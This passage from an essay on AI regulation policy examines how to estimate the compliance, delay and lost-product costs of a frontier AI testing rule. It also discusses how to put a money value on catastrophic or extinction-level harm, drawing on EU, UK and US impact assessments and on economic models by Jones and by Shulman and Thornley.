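The argument is ambitious, and its foundation is unsettled because lawyers still debate the exact scope of the precautionary principle, as the paper notes. Even if every state accepted the duty, an agency could not use it to decide whether to spend $500 million a year on testing or $5 billion. The duty would stop a government from using uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing, which is about as far as the weak precautionary principle goes.

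A more direct answer to McGinnis is that a cost-benefit analysis counts the effects of the rule, not of the technology, so the total gains from AI are the wrong thing to compare with the risk. Large future gains add to the case for safety, because extinction would destroy them, but they also raise the cost of each month of delay. If AI is worth as much as McGinnis believes, the example rule may cost far more than the estimated $500 million a year.

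## Estimating what a rule will cost before the products exist

The example rule's $500 million a year is an assumption, and an agency proposing a real rule would have to replace it with an estimate. The estimate should cover four kinds of cost:

- Compliance work includes testing, security, paperwork and legal advice, along with the government's own spending on enforcement.
- Delay costs users and developers whatever a finished model would have been worth to them while it waits for approval.
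- Some products never reach the market, because the rule forbids them or makes them unprofitable.
- Competition changes if small firms struggle to pay for compliance, or if developers abroad gain customers or stop selling in the country.

Compliance costs get the most attention because analysts can estimate them from hours and wages. Estimating the other costs requires guessing how people would have used products that do not exist yet.

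### The standard cost model

Many governments estimate compliance work with the standard cost model. An analyst divides the rule into tasks, multiplies the hours each task takes by the hourly wage and by the number of firms that must do it, and adds up the results:

cost = sum over all tasks of (hours × wage × firms)

Purchases such as software and outside services add to the total. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023) includes a simple estimate of the cost of reading new guidance. Officials assumed that reading 60 pages at three minutes a page would take three hours, at a labor cost of £36.45 an hour. The cost is £109 for a small firm, where one employee reads the guidance, and £2,187 for a large firm, where 20 do.

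With frontier AI, every term in the formula is partly a guess. The tasks depend on tests that nobody has designed yet. The hours rise with the model's abilities and fall as AI does more of the testing. The wage depends on how many people know how to run such tests, and requiring the tests will probably raise it. Few companies train frontier models, but the number of firms covered changes with the rule's threshold and the price of computing power.

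### European and British estimates

Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, applied the model to the proposal that became the EU's AI Act. They used tables from Germany's Federal Statistical Office, which give standard times for administrative tasks of different difficulty, and checked their results in workshops with companies and other experts. Their unit was a single AI product that costs €170,000 to develop. Compliance for such a product would cost €29,277 a year:

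| Requirement | Cost per product |
|---|---|
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Training data | €2,763 |

Certification would add €16,800 to €23,000. If 10 percent of AI products counted as high-risk, the total in 2025 would be between €1.6 billion and €3.3 billion. Renda and colleagues left out the fees of outside lawyers and consultants, which vary widely between firms. They thought costs in 2025 would be about 36 percent lower after allowing for learning and for work that companies would do anyway. They called their estimates tentative, partly because certification bodies could not easily price a test that nobody had defined yet.

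These figures are hard to apply to frontier AI. In 2023, training a model at the threshold used in several American proposals cost roughly $100 million, according to *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI. Compliance for such a model would cost $17 million a year if it took the same share of development costs as in the European study, about 17 percent, but about €29,000 if it took the same amount of work. These estimates differ by a factor of several hundred, and the European study gives no reason to prefer either.

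In Britain, most of the estimated cost came from firms outside the AI industry. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology put the cost of EU-style requirements with a central regulator at £7.6 billion over ten years, of which £6.7 billion was for compliance. In its worked example for 2023, the country's 3,388 AI businesses would spend £49 million on compliance, while the roughly 573,000 businesses in other industries that use AI would spend £513 million. Officials assumed that 40 percent of the businesses in this second group would have to act, at half the cost per business. Assuming 30 percent instead would have cut the year's total by £128 million, more than twice what the AI businesses would spend.

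The department preferred a lighter option, under which existing regulators would take account of a set of principles. Officials estimated its cost at only £387 million, largely because they assumed that fewer companies would act and that each would spend a tenth as much as under the EU-style rules. Even this option had an estimated net loss of £351 million. Officials counted £36 million in benefits from greater public trust in AI, but put no money value on the harm that regulation would prevent.

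Frontier Economics' *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023), which the British government commissioned, goes beyond compliance work. In the annexes, *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance*, the consultants object that Renda and colleagues stopped there, which leaves out higher prices, prohibited products, and changes in trust and investment. Their own model starts from the projected revenue of British AI developers between 2023 and 2032. It compares a central AI regulator, and separately a system of existing sector regulators, with no new rules, and changes the revenue in four ways:

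1. Developers of prohibited systems leave the market, and all their revenue disappears.
2. The remaining developers pass half of their compliance costs on to customers, and each £1 of higher prices loses 50p of revenue. Firms whose remaining costs exceed their profits close, and the survivors spend less on research.
3. Customers trust AI slightly more and buy more of it, by 0.4 percent under a central regulator and 0.8 percent under sector regulators.
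4. Uncertainty about the new rules reduces venture capital investment for two years. The consultants based the size of this effect on how far an index of policy uncertainty rose when the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018.

Prohibition cost the most revenue in both systems, and small firms were the most likely to close because of compliance costs. But the revenue ranking depends heavily on how the model treats each kind of exit. The model assumes that a prohibited firm has the average revenue for its size, whereas compliance costs drive out the firms with the least revenue. The central regulator's prohibitions cost twice as much as the sector regulators' because the consultants assumed that it would prohibit 3.2 percent of firms instead of 1.6 percent. They based such assumptions on little more than the literature, interviews with seven AI companies, a workshop with seven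 more, and conversations with one regulator and two AI experts.

The government's own assessment reversed the ranking, putting lost profits from prohibited systems and closed businesses at £484 million under EU-style rules and compliance at £6.7 billion. The two results are compatible, because Frontier Economics counted lost revenue among AI developers, while the department counted lost profit and included compliance by businesses in every industry. Lost revenue overstates the cost to society, since the staff of a closed firm can find other work, and lost profit leaves out what the product was worth to its users beyond the price. Frontier Economics also could not quantify the harm that prohibition prevents, so its finding that prohibition is the most expensive tool does not show that it is the worst one.

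### American estimates

*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, includes two American estimates. One covers the rules that California's privacy agency proposed for companies handling personal data. The state's economists assumed that a risk assessment would take a business 120 hours in the first year, at $56.40 an hour. They got that wage by averaging the wages of an office worker, a compliance officer and a lawyer, which assumes that each does a third of the work. The estimated cost was $6,768 per business.

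The economists did not know how many of the 52,326 businesses covered by California's privacy law would have to do an assessment. They calculated the cost if 25, 50 or 100 percent of them had to, and averaged the three results to get $207 million in the first year. For the rules on automated decisions, they assumed 240 to 360 hours of programming per business and estimated a cost of $835 million. They expected each later year to cost 15 to 30 percent as much as the first.

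Rinehart objects to the averaging because the top figure is the right one if every business has to comply. The wage may also be too low for small businesses, which often hire consultants. At the $148 an hour that Rinehart found for cybersecurity consultants, the same 120 hours would cost $17,760.

The other estimate is for a rule more like the example. In 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring quarterly reports from companies that develop the most advanced models or own very large computing clusters. The bureau expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies and estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total. It did not convert the hours into dollars, but at the $100.61 an hour that California's economists used for lawyers, they would cost about $500,000 a year, a thousandth of the example rule's cost. Three business associations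 told the bureau that its estimate was much too low, but even at ten times the hours, reporting would be cheap compared with testing or security. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal.

Rinehart then asked three language models to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours for each rule. These were their answers for the first year:

| Rule | Official estimate | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
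|---|---|---|---|
| California risk assessments | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| California automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| Federal reporting on frontier models | 333 | 280 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) |

The first-year figures do not quite support Rinehart's conclusion that officials systematically underestimate the burden, since ChatGPT's estimates are partly or wholly below the official ones for all three rules. Models trained on much of the same text may also make the same mistakes, and nobody had measured the true hours. The models' estimates agreed more for later years. For risk assessments, ChatGPT's estimate was 40 to 150 hours a year and the other models' were 150 to 240, while the official estimate was 18 to 36. That could be a reason for an agency to ask a few companies how long their annual reviews take.

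The hour estimates are more useful than the article's ten-year dollar totals, which appear to be about ten times too high. Risk assessments would cost $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each of the next nine. At a 2 percent discount rate, that adds up to between $0.5 billion and $0.7 billion, but the article gives $4 billion to $7 billion.

### Forecasts and actual costs

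Economists can check the cost forecasts for some older rules against the actual costs. In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000), Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson did this for 28 rules, mostly on the environment and workplace safety. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 of them and too low for 3.

For most of the federal rules, forecasts of the cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution, were too low about as often as they were too high. Forecasts of total cost were too high largely because analysts had misjudged the baseline or because some firms did not comply. When a rule costs less because it changes less, it also does less good, so the forecasts of benefits were probably too high as well. Analysts consistently overestimated unit costs only for rules that used economic incentives, which gave companies a reason to look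 for cheaper methods, and the companies found ones that nobody had foreseen. In 2005, OMB reviewed 47 past rules and also found that agencies tended to overestimate both benefits and costs.

These samples are small and include only rules that somebody went back to study. Individual estimates can also be far too high or too low. Rinehart reports that in 2018 the Government Accountability Office examined 200 official estimates of paperwork and found one as much as $270 million too low and another more than 12 million hours too high.

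Technology can make a forecast out of date before a rule takes effect. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* gives the example of President Obama's Clean Power Plan for power stations, whose estimated costs fell well below the first forecast as renewable energy became cheaper. The Supreme Court suspended the plan in 2016 and it never took effect, so both figures are forecasts. The paper also gives an example of safety rules that raised costs, in which quality control requirements in the nuclear industry have created a "nuclear premium" on ordinary materials. By one estimate, this premium makes up 23 percent of the cost of concrete in a plant and 41 percent of the cost of steel.

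If a frontier AI rule tells developers what level of safety to reach, they can look for cheaper ways to reach it, and today's estimate of the cost per model will probably be too high. If the rule instead prescribes a procedure and officials keep adding to it, the cost of AI testing could rise, as the cost of nuclear construction did.

### Delay and lost products

Comparisons of this kind mostly count what firms spent and leave out the products they gave up. The Cato Institute paper counts such products as a cost but doesn't estimate their value. Its main evidence is the gap between the United States and Europe, which it considers overregulated. Of the world's 50 largest technology companies, 36 are American and 3 are European, and US startups raised 165 percent more venture capital in 2023 than EU startups. Regulation may be part of the reason, but many of the American companies were already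 very large when the GDPR took effect, and Europe also has smaller capital markets and two dozen official languages.

Studies of a single rule are better evidence. A working paper cited in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* found that the GDPR caused about a third of the apps in Google's store to disappear. It estimated that consumer surplus, the value users get from apps beyond what they pay, also fell by about a third, so the missing apps apparently included some that people wanted. Frontier Economics cites a 2019 study by Jia and colleagues, which found that venture funding for European technology firms fell in the short run by a double-digit percentage relative to funding for American firms. Both results concern a privacy law that applied to nearly every company with European customers. A testing rule for a handful of frontier developers would directly affect far fewer firms,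 although thousands of other products may depend on their models.

The cost of delay is the length of the delay multiplied by how much more the new model is worth per month than the best model people already have. Nobody can know in advance whether that extra value will be closer to $1 billion a year, which would make a month's delay cost about $83 million, or $100 billion a year, which would make it cost $8.3 billion.

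A developer's loss from a delayed model is a poor guide to society's loss. When only one company's model is late, many customers will use a competitor's, so the company may lose a great deal while society loses little. If the rule delays every company equally, customers cannot switch, and society may lose more than the developers do.

The Cato Institute paper cites what it calls bullish projections, by Goldman Sachs and others, that AI could raise world output by 2 to 10 percent within a few years. Two percent of world output is more than $2 trillion a year. A rule that held back a thousandth of that gain would cost over $2 billion a year, four times as much as the example rule. An estimate that leaves out delay and lost products is therefore almost certainly too low, possibly by more than the entire cost of compliance. But an estimate that counts every benefit AI might ever bring as a cost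 of one testing rule will be too high by even more.

Effects abroad are even harder to estimate. Many of the companies that Frontier Economics interviewed expected to follow the strictest country's rules everywhere, to avoid building separate versions of their products. If frontier developers did the same, the first country to adopt strict rules would impose costs, and perhaps bring benefits, in many other countries, and a second country that adopted similar rules would add little to developers' costs. Other developers might release their models later in the strict country, or not at all.

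### When AI does the compliance work

AI may also reduce the cost of regulating AI. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* argues that cost forecasts will be too high if they assume people will keep doing all the work. Developers already use AI models to search other models for weaknesses. AI could also run safety tests, write the reports a rule requires, train employees and answer a regulator's questions. In the standard cost model, this would reduce the hours term, which analysts usually estimate from past experience.

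Not every task would get cheaper. AI agents cannot guard the door of a data center, and some tests need human participants. If a rule forbids a developer to release a model for six months, better software will not shorten the wait, which may become more expensive as models become more valuable. Automation therefore reduces the costs that analysts can estimate best, but does least to reduce the cost of delay, which they usually leave out.

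The paper proposes an "automatability trigger," a legal clause that keeps a rule from taking effect until AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply. Its example is a law that would fine anyone who exports, without permission, a model that makes it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. The law would take effect a month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated system could tell which models it covers. The system's false positive and false negative rates could each be no more than 1 percent. It would also have to cost no more than $10,000 per model, be available to all firms on fair terms, and produce a summary that people can check.

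This would limit the cost for every firm, whereas the usual computing-power thresholds exempt only smaller ones. It would also give AI companies a reason to build such systems by creating a market for them. The paper acknowledges that the trigger would be hard to define and could come too late if dangerous abilities arrive before the tools to detect them. Whether waiting is worth that risk depends on the value of delaying a rule, which is a separate calculation.

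The 1 percent limit could make the definition hard to apply. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system misses fewer than 1 percent of dangerous models, an official would need to test it on about 300 of them without a miss. There may never be 300 separate models that can help an amateur make a pathogen. Officials could instead use deliberately altered copies of a few models, but a system that recognizes those might still miss a new model. A trigger with a maximum price and a fixed latest date would be easier to apply, but it would no longer protect firms from high costs after that date.

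### The firm and soft parts of the $500 million

The example rule's cost can be divided in the same way. Suppose five frontier developers each release four new models a year. The other figures are also invented, and they cover only what the rule adds to what developers would do anyway.

| Part of the cost | Assumption | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Outside tests | 20 models at $4 million each | $80 million |
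| Security | 5 developers at $24 million each | $120 million |
| Delay | 20 models, half a month each, at $25 million a month | $250 million |
| Lost products and weaker competition | A round figure with no calculation behind it | $50 million |

The cost of security is the easiest to estimate. Developers already employ security staff and buy equipment, so an agency can ask for prices and compare them with those in other industries. The baseline is less certain, since developers may improve their security even without the rule. The cost of testing is somewhat harder to estimate. Testing firms can quote a price for today's models, but automation might halve it, or new dangers might require tests that cost several times as much.

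The delay could change the total more than either of these. If the outside testers can work while the developer is still preparing the release, there is no delay and the rule costs $250 million. If they delay the release by two months, the delay costs $1 billion and the whole rule costs $1.25 billion. Both totals assume that each model is worth an extra $25 million a month, a modest figure for a product that might have hundreds of millions of users. The last $50 million is little more than a placeholder for a cost that is not zero. An agency that reported only what it could document would count $200 million for tests and security, and the rule would look less than half as expensive as the example assumes.

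## Putting a money value on severe harm

An agency can look up the price of a security guard or a software test, but a lower chance of an AI disaster has no market price. When a harm has no price, regulators estimate one from a proxy market, which is a market for something related. For deaths they mostly use the labor market, because employers have to pay people more to do more dangerous jobs.

### From wages to a value per death

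Suppose workers will accept an extra 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of death for an extra $1,300 a year. Among 10,000 such workers, one more will die each year on average, and together they receive $13 million for it. That is the VSL:

VSL = extra pay / extra risk = $1,300 / 0.0001 = $13 million

Each of these workers has put a price on a small risk to their life, not on the life itself, and the analyst has scaled that price up.

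Real jobs differ in more than danger, so economists compare many of them at once with an equation such as

yearly pay = a + b × (yearly risk of death) + effects of education, experience, industry and so on

and take b as the VSL. If dangerous jobs are also dirty or involve night shifts, and the equation leaves that out, b will include pay for dirt and lost sleep. Workers may misjudge the risk, and people who choose dangerous work may mind danger less than most.

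Economists also study what people pay for bike helmets, smoke alarms and airbags. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* reports that American agencies rely mainly on wage studies, while European ones tend to use surveys. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, in a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

### Reusing a value measured elsewhere

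Agencies seldom have the time or money to measure a new value for every rule, so they take a value measured in one setting and apply it in another, a practice called benefit transfer. The Department of Transportation does this when it applies a value estimated from the wages of roofers and loggers to car passengers. The example rule extends the same figure much further, to engineered diseases and cyberattacks, to children and pensioners, and to people outside the United States.

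It is not clear how much the value of preventing a death depends on its cause. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the British Treasury have each recommended a higher value for preventing cancer deaths than accidental ones, because cancer is usually a worse way to die, and Shulman and Thornley think the same applies to deaths from nuclear winter and engineered pandemics. But *Measuring the Value of Mortality Risk Reductions in Turkey* describes a survey in Tokyo in which the amount people would pay for a given cut in risk did not differ significantly between accidents, cancer and heart disease.

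Income makes a larger difference. Analysts who move a value from country A to country B often adjust it with the formula

VSL in B = VSL in A × (income in B / income in A)^e

where e measures how strongly the value rises with income. Average income worldwide is roughly a sixth of the American average. With e at 1, the $13 million becomes about $2.2 million, and the loss from the billion-death disaster falls from $13 quadrillion to $2.2 quadrillion. Many people find it offensive to count a death in Malawi as a smaller loss than one in Ohio, and within the United States agencies avoid the problem by using the same VSL for rich and poor. The formula predicts what people can afford to pay, which is a different thing from what their lives are worth. An agency that uses one value for the whole world is making a moral choice, and should say so.

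### Asking people what they would pay

When no market gives even an approximate price for avoiding a harm, economists use stated-preference surveys, in which respondents either name an amount they would pay for some improvement or choose between options with different prices. *How to value safety in economic evaluations in health care?* lists such surveys on road safety, violent crime and clean water, among other things.

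With yes-or-no questions, the analyst works out the value from how often people accept each price. *Measuring the harm of sugar sweetened beverages and internalities associated with it* uses a standard equation, in which P is the probability that someone says yes:

log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁ × price + β₂ × cut in risk

The ratio of β₂ to β₁, ignoring the minus sign on β₁, is what people will pay for one unit of safety. If adding $1,000 to the price lowers the left-hand side by 1, and cutting the risk by 1 in 10,000 raises it by 1.3, then people will pay $1,300 for that cut. Dividing $1,300 by 1/10,000 again gives $13 million.

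The best-known weakness of these surveys is that the answers hardly depend on the size of the harm. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to keep birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. People seem to base their answers on support for the cause, or on a mental image of one oily bird, rather than on the number saved.

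The same habit would ruin a survey about AI disasters. Imagine that each of 130 million American households offered $100 to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster, whatever its size. The total would be $13 billion in each case:

| Deaths in the disaster | Expected deaths prevented | Implied value per death |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | $1.3 billion |
| 1 million | 1,000 | $13 million |
| 1 billion | 1 million | $13,000 |

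An analyst could get almost any value of a statistical life (VSL) from this survey by choosing which disaster to ask about. Because respondents are insensitive to scale, their answers overstate the importance of small disasters and greatly understate that of the largest ones.

Willingness to pay is harder to measure for unfamiliar technologies. *Validity of Willingness to Pay Measures under Preference Uncertainty* reports what people would pay to avoid solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. When respondents had to name a single figure, it was unrelated to how risky they thought the technology was (a correlation of −0.03). When they could give a range, those who saw more risk tended to offer more, but the correlation was only 0.22. Surveys on AI risk should probably let people answer with a range.

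### What the public has said about AI

No published survey appears to have asked a representative sample how many dollars they would pay for a given cut in the risk of an AI disaster, but pollsters have asked about other trade-offs. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a Gallup survey in which 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent preferred speed. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026), most of the 2,702 registered voters polled wanted stricter regulation even if the United States might lose its lead. In September, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put support for independent safety standards at 86 percent.

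These answers show which way most people lean, but no agency can convert them into dollars. "More slowly" could mean a delay of a week or a decade, and respondents who want safety standards did not have to say whether the standards are worth $2 a year or $2,000.

Analysts also can't rely on people's purchases to put a value on severe harm. *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* describes an experiment in which 482 people, but not 511 others, were told that unrestricted AI tools might erode reasoning skills. The information changed what the first group believed and raised their support for restrictions on everyone, but it had virtually no effect on what they would pay for the tools. Someone can buy a product because all their neighbors have it and still vote to limit it, so an analyst who looked only at sales would wrongly conclude that this person doesn't care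 about the risk.

Extinction is a particularly awkward subject for surveys. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,147 people in the United States and China. The median American put the chance of human extinction this century at 5 percent, but people thought the chance would have to be around 30 percent before preventing extinction became the highest priority. Reasoned arguments did little to change their minds. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested political messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk mobilized them least, while jobs and children mobilized them most. A survey would therefore probably give existential harm a low value, but that may be because it is hard to think about.

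### The three disasters at $13 million a death

The VSL best fits the smallest disaster in the example. If all 10,000 victims were American, each American's chance of dying in it would be about 1 in 34,000, which is smaller than the risks in many wage studies. The $130 billion loss is about 0.4 percent of annual U.S. GDP.

If a disaster killed a million Americans, each American's chance of dying would be 1 in 340. At the same rate, each would pay about $38,000 to avoid it, or nearly half of average output per person. If it killed a billion people worldwide, everyone on earth would have about a 1-in-8 chance of dying and would have to pay $1.6 million, more than most people earn in a lifetime. Those payments add up to $13 quadrillion, which people could not actually pay.

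This calculation fails because the value of a statistical life (VSL) is a rate for small risks. Someone who pays $1,300 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death cannot pay $13 million to avoid certain death, and would not accept that amount to die. As the risk grows, income limits what people can pay, while the least they would accept as compensation rises without limit, so very large risks have no single money value.

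A safety rule only has to make a disaster less likely. If the example rule lowered the chance of a billion deaths by one in a million, the benefit would be $13 billion, or about $1.60 for each person alive. A VSL can reasonably price a risk that small. The $13 quadrillion figure for a billion deaths is meaningless as a price, but it does little harm as a step in the calculation as long as the change in probability is tiny.

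Even then, a count of deaths leaves out the lost wealth and broken institutions that a catastrophe can cause. The workers in wage studies die one at a time, and their families, employers and hospitals carry on, but a catastrophe can destroy those as well. Covid-19 gives some idea of the size of these other losses. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate by David Cutler and Lawrence Summers that the pandemic would cost the United States $16 trillion, based on a projection of 625,000 deaths. At $13 million each, those deaths come to $8.1 trillion, about half of the total.

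Counting future generations also raises the value, by an amount that depends on whether people think the unborn have a claim to exist. In a survey by Schubert and colleagues, which Shulman and Thornley describe, 23 percent of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 percent when the researchers prompted people to consider long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when they asked them to suppose that the future would be much better than the present.

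Several factors lower the money value people place on avoiding severe harm. Most of the world is poorer than the United States, and even rich people have limited money to spend on avoiding larger risks. Growiec and Prettner (2025) also argue, in *The Paradox of Doom*, that a risk of extinction makes people more impatient because they are less likely to have a future to save for. Impatient people pay less for future safety, including safety from extinction.

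### How much risk is AI growth worth?

The Stanford economist Charles Jones has built two models that put the value of life at the center of AI policy. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks when a society should stop using an AI that brings rapid growth but might kill everyone. In the simpler version, each year of use raises consumption by g and carries a probability δ of extinction. Let v be the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. One more year is worth the gamble as long as

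δ × v < g

Jones values a year of life at $250,000 and consumption at about $40,000 a year, so the ratio v is about 6. With growth of 10 percent, the dividing line is an extinction risk of 10/6, or about 1.7 percent a year. If the risk is 2 percent, society should never switch the AI on. If it is 1 percent, society should use the AI until people are rich enough that v has risen to 10. Jones calls the 1 and 2 percent figures "completely made up."

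How long that takes depends on risk aversion, which Weitzman writes as η and Jones as γ. If γ is 1, v rises so slowly that society should run the AI for 40 years, accept a one-in-three chance of extinction and become 55 times richer. If γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with a 4 percent chance of extinction and consumption 57 percent higher.

The richer version of the model has a single gamble at the start. If humanity survives, consumption grows at 10 percent a year instead of 2 percent, or becomes infinite at once, and AI may also halve the death rate, so that people live to 200 on average instead of 100. These are the highest extinction risks that society should accept:

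| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Risk aversion (γ) affects the results most when AI only makes people richer. When γ is above 1, consumption can improve life only up to a limit, so even infinite wealth is worth only a small risk. Risk aversion matters less when AI also lengthens lives, because years of life gained are in the same units as years of life lost. If AI halves the death rate, raising γ from 2 to 3 hardly changes the acceptable risk. If society also discounts the future very little, the model implies that it should accept a risk of about 90 percent in exchange for longer lives, which seems to be a reason to distrust the model.

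Jones notes that the model leaves out safety research. If a delay would lower the risk, society should wait, even if the gamble passes the test. Jones also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person's risk is the same, but many people think extinction is worse. *'The AI Dilemma'* extends the simple model by letting the economy grow without AI too, which weakens the case for accepting high risks.

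A planner who would accept a gamble may still pay a great deal for better odds. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner with a risk aversion of 1 would give up at least 70 percent of yearly consumption to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction.

People also differ in how much risk they would accept, although a bad gamble would harm everyone. The model implies that poor people should be more willing to gamble than rich people, because extra consumption benefits them more. Jones told SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, that the entrepreneurs who design AI may also be more tolerant of risk than the average person.

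### How much to spend on lowering the risk

The second model takes AI development as given. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of its output when facing a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person. Spread over 20 years, that would be roughly 5 percent of output a year.

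The model adds that spending may not work. If society spends x, the extinction risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α is how well the money works. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1 percent over a decade and φ is one half. Jones sets α so that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

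| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including an initial risk from 0 to 2 percent. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones summed up the results as at least 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

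These percentages are hard to reconcile with the value of life used to calculate them. Spending 15.8 percent of income for ten years costs about 1.6 years' income and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. In the model, a person's remaining life after the decade is worth about 120 years' income, so the lower risk is worth about 0.4 years' income, a quarter of the cost. The formula seems to compare the value of that remaining life, in years of income, with one year of spending instead of ten. If all ten years are counted, the best amount to spend in the baseline is zero. It rises to about 5 percent of GDP if one future generation is counted. Without future generations, the initial risk would have to be 10 percent instead of 1 percent for the best amount to return to 15.8 percent.

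The simpler argument about $100,000 per person holds only for spending that removes the whole risk. The most important assumption is therefore how much risk each dollar removes, and it has the least evidence behind it. At Jones's baseline rate, the example rule's $500 million would lower the chance of extinction by about 1 in 18 million. That would save an expected 19 American lives, worth about $250 million, or half the rule's cost. Worldwide, it would save about 460, worth $6 billion, or 12 times the cost. Testing aimed at the most dangerous models might reduce risk far more per dollar than the average spending in Jones's model, or it might not reduce it at all.

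### What ordinary rules already justify

Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion with simpler arithmetic. They argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if they give no weight to future generations. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and combine the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century: 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war. If the risk is spread evenly over the century, an American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

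They then propose a package of measures, including vaccines, monitoring of waterways for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research, at a cost of less than $400 billion over the decade. The benefit follows in four steps:

1. The package lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points.
2. At least five in nine people would die in one, so each American's risk falls by about 0.055 points. For 330 million people, that is 181,500 expected lives.
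3. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting at 7 percent for ten years leaves $646 billion, well above the cost.

About 80 percent of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley consider a 0.5-point cut in risk a better estimate. With that cut, a value of $11.8 million per statistical life and a 3 percent discount rate, the package's benefits would be more than 20 times its cost.

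The calculation makes cautious assumptions at every step except the first. Shulman and Thornley defend the 0.1 points by asking readers to imagine many worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That may be true, but at 0.05 points the benefit would be $323 billion and the package would fail the cost-benefit test. The risk estimates are one philosopher's judgment, although others have published similar ones.

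A bigger problem for AI regulation is that most of the package's money goes elsewhere. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of it. Shulman and Thornley say the pandemic measures would pass a cost-benefit test on their own, even if they only made another Covid-19 less likely, so the result for the whole package does not show that the AI part is worth its cost. The package also doesn't include a rule that holds back products, so an agency considering one would have to add the cost of holding them back.

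Shulman and Thornley suggest including future generations by counting what people alive today would pay on their behalf. The Justice Department set a precedent when it counted what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year for refuges where survivors could rebuild after a catastrophe, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on them. This method keeps the unborn from outweighing everyone else, but it also makes the value placed on them depend on surveys, which measure scale poorly.

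### Which way the errors run

For a disaster with 10,000 deaths, the VSL is a reasonable guide, though probably a little low because it leaves out damaged property and lost business. For a million deaths, it understates the loss more seriously. If an AI disaster resembled the pandemic, counting only deaths would miss about half of the loss, and an attack that also brought down banks or power grids could do much more damage per death. Using American values for victims in poorer countries, however, tends to make the estimate too high.

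For a disaster that kills a billion people or more, whether the VSL gives too high or too low a figure depends on what the agency is trying to measure. The $13 quadrillion figure is far more than living people would pay to prevent a certain disaster. But for anyone who thinks the future matters, it is less than the value of everything that would be lost, and nobody can say by how much. When a safety rule changes the probability of disaster only slightly, people can afford what the VSL implies, but the VSL still leaves out some of the losses. It therefore most likely undervalues what the rule does about the worst cases, and surveys would undervalue it further.

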